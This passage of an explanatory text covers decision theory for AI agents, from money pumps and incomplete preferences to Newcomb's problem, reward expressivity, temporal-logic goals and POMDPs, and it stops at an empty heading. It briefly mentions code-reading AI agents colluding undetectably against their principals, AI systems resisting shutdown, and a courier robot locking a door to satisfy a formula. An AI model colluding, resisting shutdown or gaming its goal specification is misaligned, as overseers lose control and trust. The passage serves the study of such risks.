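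The rule can make an agent reverse its preferences when information arrives in stages. Suppose the agent holds bet IV and then learns that the ball is not yellow. If it updates every distribution by Bayes's rule, the probability of red is now at least 1/3, while the probability of black may be 0. It would now pay a small fee to exchange bet IV for bet III, although it preferred IV at the start and both bets pay the same on yellow. An agent that foresees this may prefer not to learn whether the ball is yellow, even if the information is free.

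### Money pumps

Losses of this kind are the usual reason for thinking an agent ought to satisfy the axioms. In a money pump, somebody uses an agent's preferences to get it to pay for something it could have kept for free. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) begins with a professor who can have one of three contracts: a full professorship at $5,000 (A), an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) or an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). The professor prefers A to B and B to C, because each step up in rank costs only a little pay, but prefers C to A because C pays much more. Starting with A, the professor pays the dean $20 to switch to C, $20 to switch to B and $20 to switch back to A, and ends up with the original contract and $60 less.

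A professor who knew all the offers in advance could avoid this by refusing one of them at the right moment. Gustafsson therefore arranges the offers so that foresight does not help. The professor holds A and knows that the dean will make these offers in turn:

1. Pay $20 to keep A, and hear no more offers.
2. Otherwise, swap A for B, and hear no more offers.
3. Otherwise, swap A for C, or keep A.

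The professor reasons backwards. At offer 3 the professor would choose C over A. Refusing offer 2 would therefore lead to C, so the professor would accept B. Refusing offer 1 would then lead to B, and the professor prefers A to B by more than $20. So the professor pays $20 at offer 1 for contract A, which the professor would have kept for free by refusing every offer.

This argument against cycles is strong because it assumes very little about how the agent reasons. Gustafsson's case for continuity is weaker, and he calls it only "almost" a money-pump argument. An owner who accepts no risk of an intrusion would pay a fixed fee to remove any risk, even one in a trillion. Somebody could collect the fee for doing almost nothing, but the owner does get a slightly lower risk in return and may think that worth the fee.

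### Must preferences be complete?

*An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe--Aumann Representation* (2026) quotes Aumann calling completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms. *Pick the sugar* gives Bradley's example of someone who cannot compare a scuba holiday with a safari. This inability, called a preferential gap, differs from indifference. An indifferent person would choose the safari if it became $10 cheaper, while a person with a preferential gap would still find both holidays acceptable.

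van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025), in *Small amendment arguments*, show that insensitivity to small changes reveals incompleteness only under certain further conditions of rationality. But gaps also arise naturally from uncertainty. An agent with a set of probability distributions may prefer one act to another only when every distribution favours it, and otherwise have no preference. These are called Bewley preferences, and *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* (2025) studies a wider family that can violate transitivity as well as completeness.

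Gustafsson argues that such gaps are irrational. Completeness, as he understands it, does not require an agent to store a ranking of every pair of options. The agent only needs a way to rank two options if it compares them, just as a calculator can add numbers without storing every sum. He then constructs a money pump for agents with gaps. Suppose the traveller holds a scuba ticket, has no preference between the holidays even if one costs up to $20 extra, and knows that these choices are coming:

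1. Pay $10 to keep the scuba ticket and end the offers, or continue.
2. Pay $20 to keep the scuba ticket and end the offers, or continue.
3. Swap it for a safari ticket at no cost and end the offers, or continue.
4. Keep the scuba ticket at no cost, or swap it for a safari ticket and pay $10.

At choice 4 the traveller has no preference, so either option is permissible. Continuing at choice 3 could therefore lead to a safari that costs $10, and could not lead to anything the traveller prefers to a free safari, so a cautious traveller takes the free safari. Choice 2 is then between scuba for $20 and a free safari, and either is permissible. Continuing at choice 1 could therefore lead to paying $20 for scuba, and could not lead to anything the traveller prefers to paying $10 for it. The traveller pays $10 for a scuba ticket that they would have kept for free by continuing to the end.

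The argument relies on what Gustafsson calls decision-tree separability, the assumption that what is rational at one point depends only on what the agent can still reach from there. Without that assumption, the traveller can avoid the pump by never choosing anything worse than an option already turned down. After refusing to pay $10 for scuba, the traveller will not pay $20 for it, and after refusing a free safari, will not pay $10 for one. Under this rule, continuing leads to either free scuba or a free safari, so the traveller has no reason to pay at choice 1.

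Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) turns this idea into a general rule, dynamic strong maximality. Among the plans that are acceptable now, the agent picks any that was not strictly worse than another of them at an earlier point. Petersen proves that an agent that reasons backwards with this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when chance affects the results. The proof assumes that no cycle in the agent's preferences contains a strict preference. The gaps in the preferences can then always be filled without contradiction, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, most decision theorists think rationality requires no more than that.

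Gustafsson anticipates replies of this type. At choice 4 the free safari is no longer available, and the traveller has no preference between free scuba and a safari for $10. The traveller's earlier refusal of a better offer is a sunk cost, so it is hard to see why taking the safari would be irrational.

This may be a good answer about what rationality requires of a person, but it matters less to someone building a machine. A designer can program the courier to remember which offers it has refused, and the courier will then avoid the loss whether or not rationality requires the rule. Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) distinguishes the claim that agents are rationally required to satisfy an axiom, which philosophers usually argue for, from the claim that sufficiently advanced AI systems will satisfy it, which writers on AI safety have inferred. Petersen's result undermines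 that inference for completeness, because it describes agents that have gaps in their preferences and still avoid exploitation.

The rule raises another worry, which Petersen calls trammelling. After enough choices, an agent with gaps in its preferences might behave exactly as if it had none. This matters for Thornley's proposal to use such gaps to build AI systems that do not resist shutdown. Petersen replies with the example of a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot rank hay against water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have set off for the water. This reply does not cover agents that meet options they had never considered, but for those Petersen proves that the number of mutually incomparable options limits how many gaps can close.

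An agent that prefers one lottery to another should, it seems, prefer at least one possible outcome of the first to at least one of the second. Lederman (2023) proves that, given some other plausible assumptions, agents with incomplete preferences cannot satisfy both this principle and independence.

### What follows for AI systems

If competitors exploit every inconsistency, the agents that survive may look like expected-utility maximisers even if nobody designed them that way. Levine gives this as one reason to model AI systems as maximisers. Another is that reinforcement learning trains them on a numerical objective.

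Harris, summarising a paper by the philosopher Adam Bales, breaks the argument into the claims that AI will avoid exploitation, that avoiding exploitation means maximising expected utility, and that we can predict what maximisers will do. Bales rejects all three. The case of the traveller counts against the second claim. Against the first, Bales argues that behaving as a maximiser can have substantial drawbacks and limited benefits. For example, a courier that nobody tries to cheat gains little from checking its preferences for cycles.

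The claim about prediction fails because the theory allows any utility function. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that even an agent that does nothing maximises some utility function, such as one that gives 1 to doing nothing and 0 to everything else. To predict what an AI system will do, one needs to know something about its utilities, perhaps from how its developers trained it.

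Exact maximisation may also take too long. A courier can deliver 20 parcels in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ different orders, and a program that compared a billion of them per second would need 77 years. Better algorithms solve a problem of this size quickly, but no known algorithm solves every routing problem in time polynomial in the number of stops. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Camara that applies to choice in general. An agent with one of some simple utility functions can satisfy the axioms in polynomial time, but for a large class of other functions it cannot both satisfy the axioms and maximise the function in that time. In those cases, the agent can either maximise approximately or satisfy the axioms and score poorly on its original utility function.

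In 1995, Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed a standard that accounts for the time a program spends deciding. A program is bounded optimal for a given machine and class of environments if no other program that the machine can run has a higher expected utility in those environments. The standard applies to the whole program rather than to each action separately.

Suppose the courier can compare the two routes exactly, but this takes so long that every intact delivery is late. The slow route then has an expected utility of 0.99 × 0.8 = 0.792, and the fast route has 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. A program that always takes the slow route without comparing anything gets 0.812, so it is the better program for this job. But finding the best program may be harder than planning any single delivery. Russell and Subramanian also defined a weaker standard that lets the program run on a machine faster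 by some constant factor, which makes good programs easier to construct.

### When others can predict the choice

So far the probabilities have not depended on how the agent chooses, but they may if somebody can predict the agent, which is easy when others can read and run its code. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969 and credited to the physicist William Newcomb.

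An agent can take either a closed box or both the closed box and an open one that contains $1,000. Before the agent chooses, a predictor that is right 99 per cent of the time puts $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicts that the agent will take only that box, and leaves it empty if it predicts that the agent will take both.

The expected utility of an act A is the sum of P_A(o) u(o) over the outcomes o, where u(o) is the utility of o and P_A(o) is the probability of o on the supposition that the agent chooses A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* distinguishes two ways to understand that supposition.

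Evidential decision theory uses the ordinary conditional probability of the outcome given the act. Taking only the closed box is strong evidence that the million is there. If utility is equal to money, the expected values are

closed box only: 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000;

both boxes: 0.01 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = 11,000.

The agent takes only the closed box, and would do so with any predictor that is right more than 50.05 per cent of the time.

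Causal decision theory counts only what the act can cause, and the agent's choice cannot change what is in the closed box. If q is the probability that the million is already there, taking only the closed box is worth 1,000,000q and taking both is worth 1,000,000q + 1,000, so taking both is better by 1,000 whatever q is.

The main objection to evidential decision theory is that it can recommend avoiding a symptom of a problem as if the symptom were the cause. Suppose a worn battery makes couriers choose the ramp, because the ramp is shorter, and also makes them break down. Fleet records show that couriers on the ramp break down more often. A courier that follows evidential decision theory may therefore avoid the ramp, although a longer route would not improve its battery. Defenders reply that if the courier can read its own battery level, its choice of route gives it no further information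 about the battery.

Critics of causal decision theory object that agents that follow it end up poorer. Agents that take both boxes leave with $11,000 on average, and those that take only the closed box leave with $990,000. Defenders reply that the predictor rewards people for choosing badly, and that an agent that finds the closed box empty would have left with nothing if it had taken only that box. This reply is less reassuring for a designer, because if the predictor reads the courier's code before filling the box, the code causes the prediction. By the causal theory's own calculation, the designer should then install a rule that takes only the closed box.

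Functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed in 2017, gives the agent itself this reason. The theory treats a decision as the output of a mathematical function that both the agent and an accurate predictor compute. The agent chooses the output that would have the best results if it occurred everywhere the function is computed. In Newcomb's problem, the agent takes only the closed box, because a different output would have changed the prediction. The courier still takes the ramp, because the battery does not compute the courier's decision function.

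Functional decision theory needs an account of what would be true if a fixed function had a different output, and no such account is generally accepted. If a program in fact takes one box, then "this program takes both boxes" is mathematically false, so assuming it leads to a contradiction, from which anything follows. The theory also needs a way to tell whether a predictor that uses quite different code is computing the same function.

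Programs that read each other's code can also use prediction to cooperate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Levine describes a program called CliqueBot that cooperates only if the other program's code is identical to its own. No defector can exploit it, but it defects even against an equivalent program whose code differs only in spacing.

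A program called FairBot cooperates if it can prove, from the axioms of arithmetic, that the other program will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on a proof about the other. This follows from a theorem of the logician Martin Löb: if arithmetic proves "if φ is provable, then φ", it also proves φ. Let φ be "both FairBots cooperate". If a proof of φ exists, each FairBot will find the proof it needs and cooperate, and arithmetic can prove this. By Löb's theorem, arithmetic therefore proves φ, so both programs cooperate.

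FairBot is allowed to search through proofs of any length, which no real program can do. A version with a length limit also cooperates with its copy if the limit is high enough, but how high is an open problem. Levine also warns that AI agents able to read each other's code could collude against the people they work for, in ways those people could not detect.

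## Writing the goal down as a reward or a temporal formula

A utility function assigns a number to a whole outcome. A courier robot that acts every minute for years also needs feedback along the way, so engineers often give it a reward, which is a number received at each step. The usual setting is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of:

- a finite set of states and a finite set of actions;
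- a start state;
- transition probabilities T(s, a, s′), the chance of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s;
- a reward R(s, a, s′) for each such move;
- a discount factor γ, usually between 0 and 1, by which a reward t steps in the future counts γᵗ times as much as the same reward now.

The agent sees the current state, and a policy's value is the expected sum R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + … that it produces. The reward is called Markov because it depends only on the latest move, not on the moves before it.

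Suppose a panel shows the courier whether room 4 is in use. Delivering to the empty room earns 10 and ends the task, walking in on people costs 50, and waiting earns nothing. If the room is in use, it becomes free within a minute with probability 0.1. With γ = 0.95 per minute, the value V of waiting outside a room in use satisfies

V = 0.95 × (0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × V), so V ≈ 6.6.

The courier therefore waits while the room is in use and goes in when it is free. This policy needs no memory, and *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) notes that every MDP has an optimal policy of this kind.

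### When a goal fits into a reward

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that every goal can be treated as maximising the expected sum of a reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) sets out the conditions a goal must meet for this to be true. It represents a goal as a preference between probability distributions over finite histories. If the preference satisfies the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, each history h has a utility u(h). One could then define the reward for a step as the amount it adds to the utility, but that amount may depend on the whole earlier history, so the reward need not be Markov.

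Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Let A and B be two possible futures, and let t·A mean that step t happens first and A follows. The axiom requires that

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × (u(A) − u(B)),

where γ(t) is a number from 0 to 1 that may differ from step to step. In other words, putting the same step in front of two futures can shrink the difference between them but cannot reverse it. The axiom can be stated without utilities. Moving the negative terms across and dividing by 1 + γ(t) turns the equation into indifference between two lotteries, one over t·A and B and the other over t·B and A.

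Their theorem is that a preference satisfies all five axioms if and only if there are a Markov reward r and a discount γ such that

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h).

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, start from a weaker condition, memorylessness, under which the past makes no difference to how the agent ranks possible futures. They prove that each step then needs two numbers, a reward and a positive multiplier on everything later. Unlike a discount, the multiplier can be greater than 1. For example, if the courier picks up a second parcel for the same room, every later success or failure might count double. A plain sum of rewards, with every multiplier equal to 1, requires a stronger axiom, additivity. If the owner cares only about where things end up, the utility simplifies further to a number for the final state minus a number for the first.

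Some reasonable goals violate the older axioms. Suppose the owner wants the fastest delivery with at most a 10 per cent risk of an intrusion. Plan A takes ten minutes and has no risk, and plan B takes five minutes and has a 20 per cent risk, so the owner prefers A. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the courier goes or a colleague takes the parcel at no risk. The overall risk of B falls to 10 per cent, so the owner prefers B. This reversal violates independence, so neither a utility function nor a reward can represent the goal. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that maximising one reward subject to a limit on another can violate both independence and continuity.

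### A goal that no Markov reward captures

Suppose the courier travels up and down between two floors all day, by lift or by stairs. To spread the wear, the owner wants it to go up one way and come down the other. There are two states (bottom and top) and two actions (lift and stairs), and either action takes the courier to the other floor. The four policies are LL, LS, SL and SS, where the first letter is the way up and the second is the way down. The owner accepts only LS and SL.

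No Markov reward makes LS (lift up, stairs down) and SL (stairs up, lift down) the only optimal policies. An optimal policy takes an optimal action in every state it reaches. If LS and SL are both optimal, then the lift and the stairs are both optimal in each state, so LL and SS are optimal too.

This limit comes from Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. It holds even if LS and SL need not be equally good and only have to score higher than LL and SS. The courier's next location is the same whichever action it takes, so a policy's value is one number for its action on the way up plus another for its action on the way down. The values of LS and SL therefore add up to the same total as those of LL and SS, so LS and SL cannot both score higher than both LL and SS.

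The goal violates temporal γ-indifference. The owner prefers the stairs down if the courier went up by lift, and the lift down if the courier went up by stairs. Whatever the owner would prefer without knowing how the courier went up, at least one of these first steps reverses that preference or, if the owner was indifferent, creates one.

A larger state solves the problem. If the state at the top includes how the courier got there, the designer can reward the courier for switching. The designer can also use several reward signals at once. Miura's *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that, for any set of deterministic policies, there is a set of reward signals that characterises it.

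Abel and colleagues also give a polynomial-time method that finds a suitable reward or proves that none exists. It calculates how often each acceptable policy visits each state, with later visits discounted, and does the same for the policy's neighbours, which differ from it in a single action. Each policy's value is a linear function of the unknown rewards, so a linear program can find rewards that make the acceptable policies equally good and better than their neighbours.

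They ran the method on random goals in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In almost every setting, some goals had no suitable reward, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also proved that a goal may have a reward that works in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both. A designer who does not know which building the courier will work in may therefore be unable to write its reward.

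### Goals as formulas about time

Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes a goal as a formula that is true or false of a whole infinite run. It adds four operators to "and", "or" and "not".

| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| X p | p is true at the next step |
| F p | p is true now or at some later step (eventually) |
| G p | p is true now and at every later step (always) |
| p U q | q is true eventually, and p is true until then |

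If d stands for "the parcel is in room 4" and i for "the courier is inside a room in use", the owner's instruction becomes

F d ∧ G ¬i.

Operators can be nested. For example, G F c means that the courier keeps returning to its charger forever, and F G c means that it eventually stays there for good.

When chance is involved, the agent usually maximises the probability that the formula is true. This does not give "never" the priority the owner may have intended. Suppose the courier has only one chance to enter room 4, and people are inside with probability 0.2. Going in makes the formula true with probability 0.8, while staying out makes it false for certain, so the courier goes in. After one intrusion the formula is false whatever happens next, so the courier has no reason to avoid a second. An owner who wants strict priority has to rank policies lexicographically, first by the probability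 of G ¬i and then by the probability of F d.

### From formula to reward machine

A learning algorithm that expects rewards cannot use the formula directly. Engineers convert it in several steps.

1. **Label the states.** The designer marks each state of the environment with whether d and i are true in it.
2. **Build an automaton.** This is a small machine that reads the labels and keeps track of progress. The courier's has three states:

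| Automaton state | Neither d nor i | d without i | i |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undelivered | Undelivered | Delivered | Failed |
| Delivered | Delivered | Delivered | Failed |
| Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed |

3. **State which runs succeed.** A run makes the formula true if the automaton is in "Delivered" at infinitely many steps. Here, that means it gets there and never fails.
4. **Attach rewards.** For example, the machine pays 1 for each step in "Delivered" and 0 otherwise. An automaton that pays out rewards in this way is a reward machine.
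5. **Combine it with the environment.** Each state of the new MDP is a pair of an environment state and an automaton state.

The reward is Markov again in the combined MDP because the automaton state records the relevant history. In *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, Adalat and Belardinelli (2025) prove that a policy based only on the current pair is enough for their version of the construction. In the corridor, the courier can head for room 4 if the automaton is in "Undelivered" and go home if it is in "Delivered".

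A machine that gives a reward only on success leaves the agent little to learn from before its first delivery. Adalat and Belardinelli therefore let a formula have any value from 0 to 1 over a finite run. The value of F p is the highest value p has along the run, and the value of G p is the lowest, so a courier can get some reward for getting close to room 4. In their experiments, agents with these graded rewards did at least as well as agents with all-or-nothing rewards, and did better in some environments.

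The choice of rewards can also change the goal. Suppose the courier can go in now, with a 0.2 risk of an intrusion, or wait n minutes until the room is certain to be empty. Waiting is certain to make the formula true, however large n is. But with the rewards above and a discount factor of 0.99 per minute, going in now is worth 0.8 of an immediate safe delivery and waiting is worth 0.99ⁿ of one, so the courier takes the risk if n is 23 or more.

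### What each language can express

Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compare 17 formalisms for specifying a goal. One formalism is at least as expressive as another if, in every environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. They find that reward machines, linear temporal logic (LTL) and long-run average reward can each express a goal that neither of the others can. They also argue that no formalism is both highly expressive and easy to optimise with current methods.

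A discounted reward machine cannot replace LTL. Suppose room 4 is empty and the courier goes in with probability p each minute. It eventually delivers with probability 1 if p is positive, however small, and with probability 0 if p is zero. Under LTL, all positive values of p are therefore equally good, and zero is worse. A discounted sum cannot produce this ranking because it changes continuously with p. If it is the same for every positive p, it must also be the same at zero.

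| Goal language | A goal it can express | A goal it cannot express |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted Markov reward | A trade-off between speed and risk | Going up one way and down the other |
| Discounted reward machine | The same goal, by remembering the way up | Delivering eventually, with no preference for speed |
| LTL | Delivering eventually, or recharging again and again | Prompt delivery is best, late is worse and none is worst |
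| Average reward | The highest long-run rate of deliveries | Avoiding a single intrusion in an endless run of work |

Reward machines also cannot count without limit, because they have finitely many states. A machine can check that the courier collects three empty boxes after delivering three parcels, but not that it collects as many boxes as it delivered parcels, whatever the number. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli, 2025) extends reward machines with variables that can store such numbers. The agent also observes the machine's current state, including the stored values, which helped it learn tasks that depend on the past in the paper's experiments. However, the combined MDP may have infinitely many states.

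### Learning a goal about an unbounded future

If the designer knows the transition probabilities, algorithms can compute a policy that maximises the probability of satisfying an LTL formula. The problem is harder for an agent that must learn the probabilities by trial and error. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves that an algorithm can guarantee learning a near-optimal policy in every environment if and only if the formula is finitary, meaning that some fixed number of steps always settles whether it is true. "Deliver within 60 steps" is finitary, but "eventually deliver" and "always stay out" are not. The guarantee requires that, for any ε and δ, the algorithm finds, with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy whose chance of success is within ε of the best possible. The number of trials it needs may grow only polynomially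 with 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions.

The proof uses two environments that the agent cannot tell apart. Suppose the courier faces two buttons, one good and one bad. Each press works with probability p and otherwise does nothing. When a press works, the good button opens the way to room 4, and the bad button drops the courier into a locked cellar. The good button is on the left in one building and on the right in the other. A courier that always presses the good button eventually delivers with probability 1, and one that always presses the bad button never delivers.

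Until something happens, the courier can only guess which building it is in. In N trials, the chance that anything happens is at most 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, and for any fixed N there is a p small enough to bring this close to zero. Yang and colleagues derive the lower bound

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

With δ = 0.1, the courier needs at least 1,609 trials if p is one in a thousand, and about 1.6 million if p is one in a million. Since it does not know p, it can never tell whether it has run enough trials. The same two buildings rule out a guarantee for "never fall into the cellar", and Yang and colleagues construct a similar pair for every formula that is not finitary.

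Discounted rewards avoid this problem because they give little weight to the distant future. If p is so small that nothing happens in a long series of trials, any delivery is probably so far off that choosing the wrong button reduces the expected reward very little. With "eventually", a delivery in a thousand years counts as much as one today, so choosing the wrong button loses the full value of a delivery.

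Yang and colleagues describe several ways around this problem. The owner can set a deadline, which makes the goal finitary. The designer can supply a fact about the environment, such as the smallest transition probability. An algorithm can return the best guarantee it has reached so far, though it may not have reached one. The designer can also change the meaning of the operators, for example by discounting them.

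### What average reward offers instead

Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, use the long-run average reward per step, which does not favour early rewards. Under two main assumptions, their method learns from one continuous run, without resetting the agent to its starting point.

The environment must be communicating, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other, which excludes the locked cellar. The goal must also be an absolute liveness property, meaning that a run that satisfies it still does so after any finite sequence of events is added to the beginning. "Eventually deliver" qualifies, but "always stay out of rooms in use" does not, because adding an intrusion at the beginning would make it false. The method therefore covers only the delivery half of the owner's instruction.

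Combining the automaton with the environment can create new traps. For the goal "eventually stay on the ground floor for good, or eventually stay off it for good", the automaton may commit irreversibly to one alternative. Kazemi and colleagues therefore add a reset that the agent can choose at any time. It returns the automaton to its start but leaves the courier where it is. The machine gives a reward of 1 for each transition that counts towards success and a penalty for each reset. If the penalty is large enough, a policy that chooses actions using only the current environment and automaton states, and maximises the average reward, also maximises the probability of achieving the goal.

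They prove that a standard learning algorithm converges to such a policy in the limit, but without a bound on the number of steps. The required size of the penalty also depends on the environment, which the agent doesn't know. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, similarly objects that earlier methods for LTL goals need too many samples and that their guarantees depend on settings nobody knows how to choose in practice.

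The restriction on the policy's memory also matters. Suppose the goal is that the courier eventually stays at its charger for good. A courier that leaves briefly after one minute, then after two, then after three, and so on, spends almost all its time there in the long run. It can earn the same average reward as one that never leaves, but it never meets the goal.

Kazemi and colleagues compared the new method with two earlier ones based on discounting. They tried 200 random combinations of settings for each method on each problem, with 10 million steps of training and no returns to the start. On many problems, none of the combinations worked for the earlier methods. On every problem, some of the new method's combinations met the goal with probability 1. When the earlier methods could return to the start and all settings were tuned by hand, no method was consistently fastest. On one small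 grid, the new method took 1 second and the others took 20 and 10 seconds. On a larger grid, it took 16 seconds and the others took about 3.

### From the owner's sentence to the formula

All of this assumes that somebody has already turned the owner's sentence into the right formula. "Never enter a room in use" has at least two readings:

- G ¬(inside ∧ in use): the courier is never inside a room while people are using it.
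- G ((outside ∧ in use) → X outside): if the courier is outside and people are using the room, it stays outside for the next step.

The two formulas differ when somebody walks in on the courier, which violates the first but not the second. A courier that maximises the probability of satisfying the first therefore has a reason to lock the door behind it. A model checker can test whether a system satisfies either formula, but it can't determine which one the owner meant. One way to find out is to show the owner a run that satisfies only one of them.

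Rewards can miss the designer's purpose in the same way. Abel and colleagues trained an agent in a textbook grid world with a flag to reach and a fire to avoid, where the agent slips sideways on 35 per cent of its moves. They wanted it to learn either of two very cautious policies. Next to the fire, these policies move in a safe direction and rely on a slip to make progress, and never aim at the next square on the route. The usual reward for this grid, +1 for the flag and −1 for the fire, makes different policies optimal, so an agent trained on it learned behaviour that was close to the cautious policies but did not fully match either. With a reward that the researchers built from the two policies using their linear program, the agent quickly learned one of them exactly.

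## Deciding when the state of the world is hidden

An agent in a Markov decision process (MDP) always sees the current state. The courier robot outside room 4 had a panel that showed whether people were inside. Without the panel it has only clues, such as a light under the door, but it can also act to get more of them, for example by waiting and looking again. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) covers this situation. As Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) define it in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, a POMDP has the states, actions, transition probabilities T and rewards R of an MDP, and adds:

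- a finite set of observations;
- observation probabilities O(s′, a, o), the chance of observing o when action a has led to state s′.

The agent still tries to maximise the expected discounted sum of rewards. The hidden part of the state can be anything that affects what happens, including what a person wants.

### The belief state

The agent keeps a belief state b, which gives each state s a probability b(s). After it takes action a and observes o, its new probability for each state s′ is

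b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / P(o | a, b),

where the sum runs over all states s. The sum predicts how the environment has changed, and the factor O corrects the prediction by Bayes's rule. P(o | a, b) is the overall probability of the observation, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the courier has seen a light under the door and assigns probability 0.692 to a meeting in room 4. It waits a minute, during which a meeting ends with probability 0.1 and nobody new arrives. The prediction is 0.9 × 0.692 ≈ 0.623. Then the gap under the door goes dark, which is the case one time in ten when the room is in use and nine times in ten when it is empty. The corrected probability is

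(0.1 × 0.623) / (0.1 × 0.623 + 0.9 × 0.377) ≈ 0.16.

This is still above the owner's limit of 1/15, so the courier stays outside.

Once the courier has its belief state b, it no longer needs to remember what it saw before. In a POMDP, the past affects the future only through the current state, so the probability of any future event under a given plan is the average of its probabilities from each possible current state, weighted by b. The next belief state depends only on b, the action and the observation. If two histories lead to the same belief state, every plan therefore has the same prospects after both, and the agent can choose using b alone without doing worse. This turns the POMDP into an MDP whose states are belief states.

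The argument depends on the modeller's choice of states. If someone forgets to switch off the light, it stays on all day, and the courier learns no more from looking ten times than from looking once. A model with only the states "in use" and "free" would count the ten looks as independent evidence. The modeller has to add "free, with the light left on" as a separate state.

### The tiger problem

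Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the theory with an agent in front of two closed doors. One hides a tiger and the other a reward, and the tiger is equally likely to be behind either. The agent scores 10 for opening the door with the reward and −100 for opening the door with the tiger. It can also listen, which scores −1 and correctly indicates the tiger's door 85 per cent of the time. After the agent opens a door, the tiger is placed behind one of the two doors at random and the problem starts again.

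If p is the probability that the tiger is on the left, opening the door on the right has an expected reward of

10p − 100(1 − p) = 110p − 100.

| Sounds so far | Probability that the tiger is on the left | Expected reward of opening the door on the right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | −45 |
| Left | 0.85 | −6.5 |
| Left, left | 0.97 | 6.7 |
| Left, right | 0.5 | −45 |

The third row comes from 0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²) = 0.7225 / 0.745 ≈ 0.97. With one step left, listening is worth −1, so opening is better only if 110p − 100 > −1, or p > 0.9. Two sounds that agree raise p above this threshold, but one sound raises it only to 0.85.

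With two steps left, the agent should listen no matter what it believes. If it opens a door now, the tiger moves, and its best last step is to listen. If it listens now, it can open a door on its last step. Either way it listens once and opens one door, but listening first gives it more evidence for choosing the door.

With no limit on the number of steps and a discount on later rewards, an agent that starts with no information should listen until it has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other. It can do this with a small counter, without calculating probabilities. The sequences "left, left" and "left, right, left, left" both bring the counter to two and give a belief of 0.97 that the tiger is on the left. If listening is only 65 per cent reliable, the agent needs a lead of five. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that for some POMDPs no finite memory is enough to act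 optimally.

### What information is worth

The value of a piece of information is how much it raises the expected reward of the agent's best choice. Suppose the agent has one step left and no idea where the tiger is. Its best choice is to listen, which gives a reward of −1. If somebody told it where the tiger was, it would open the correct door and get a reward of 10, so the information is worth 11.

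Hearing a single sound before that last step does not raise the step's expected reward. It raises the agent's probability to 0.85, at which opening a door is still worse than listening, so the agent makes the same choice as before. Two sounds agree with probability 0.745. If they agree, the agent opens a door for an expected reward of 6.7, and otherwise it listens for −1. The expected reward of the last step is then about 4.7, which is 5.7 more than without the sounds. Listening twice reduces the total reward by only 2, so an agent that assessed one sound at a time would wrongly conclude that it should not listen.

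An agent that solves the POMDP avoids this mistake because it compares whole plans. It also needs no separate category for actions that gather information. Every action changes the state, yields an observation or does both, and a plan's expected reward accounts for these effects. For example, a courier that walks down a corridor to deliver a parcel also finds out whether the corridor is blocked.

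### How hard the planning is

A plan for a POMDP is a tree that specifies an action and then a further plan for each observation that might follow. The tiger problem has three actions and two observations, which give 3 one-step plans, 27 two-step plans, 2,187 three-step plans and more than 14 million four-step plans. Most are useless. Kaelbling and colleagues find that only five of the two-step plans are best for some belief, and their algorithm builds longer plans only from useful shorter ones. Even so, they report that the algorithm becomes impractical beyond about 15 states and 15 observations.

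Some of this difficulty is unavoidable. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2000) cites 1987 results by Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis for a horizon (the number of steps to plan for) shorter than the number of states. Under that condition, an algorithm can solve an MDP in polynomial time, but deciding whether any policy for a POMDP reaches a given expected reward is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with polynomial memory. Almost all computer scientists expect that such problems have no polynomial-time algorithm.

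With an unlimited horizon, the question is undecidable, as Garrido-Merchán (2026) notes in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*. Discounting makes this less serious in practice because rewards in the distant future count for almost nothing, so a plan with a long enough finite horizon comes as close to the best value as anyone requires. But no algorithm can determine in every case whether the best value is above or below a given number.

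Most practical planners therefore use approximations. Some calculate values only for a sample of the belief states that the agent might reach, and others simulate possible futures from states drawn from its current belief. A fast method called QMDP assumes that the agent will see the true state after its next action, so it ignores the value of any information that an action would provide.

### Keeping the belief outside a language model

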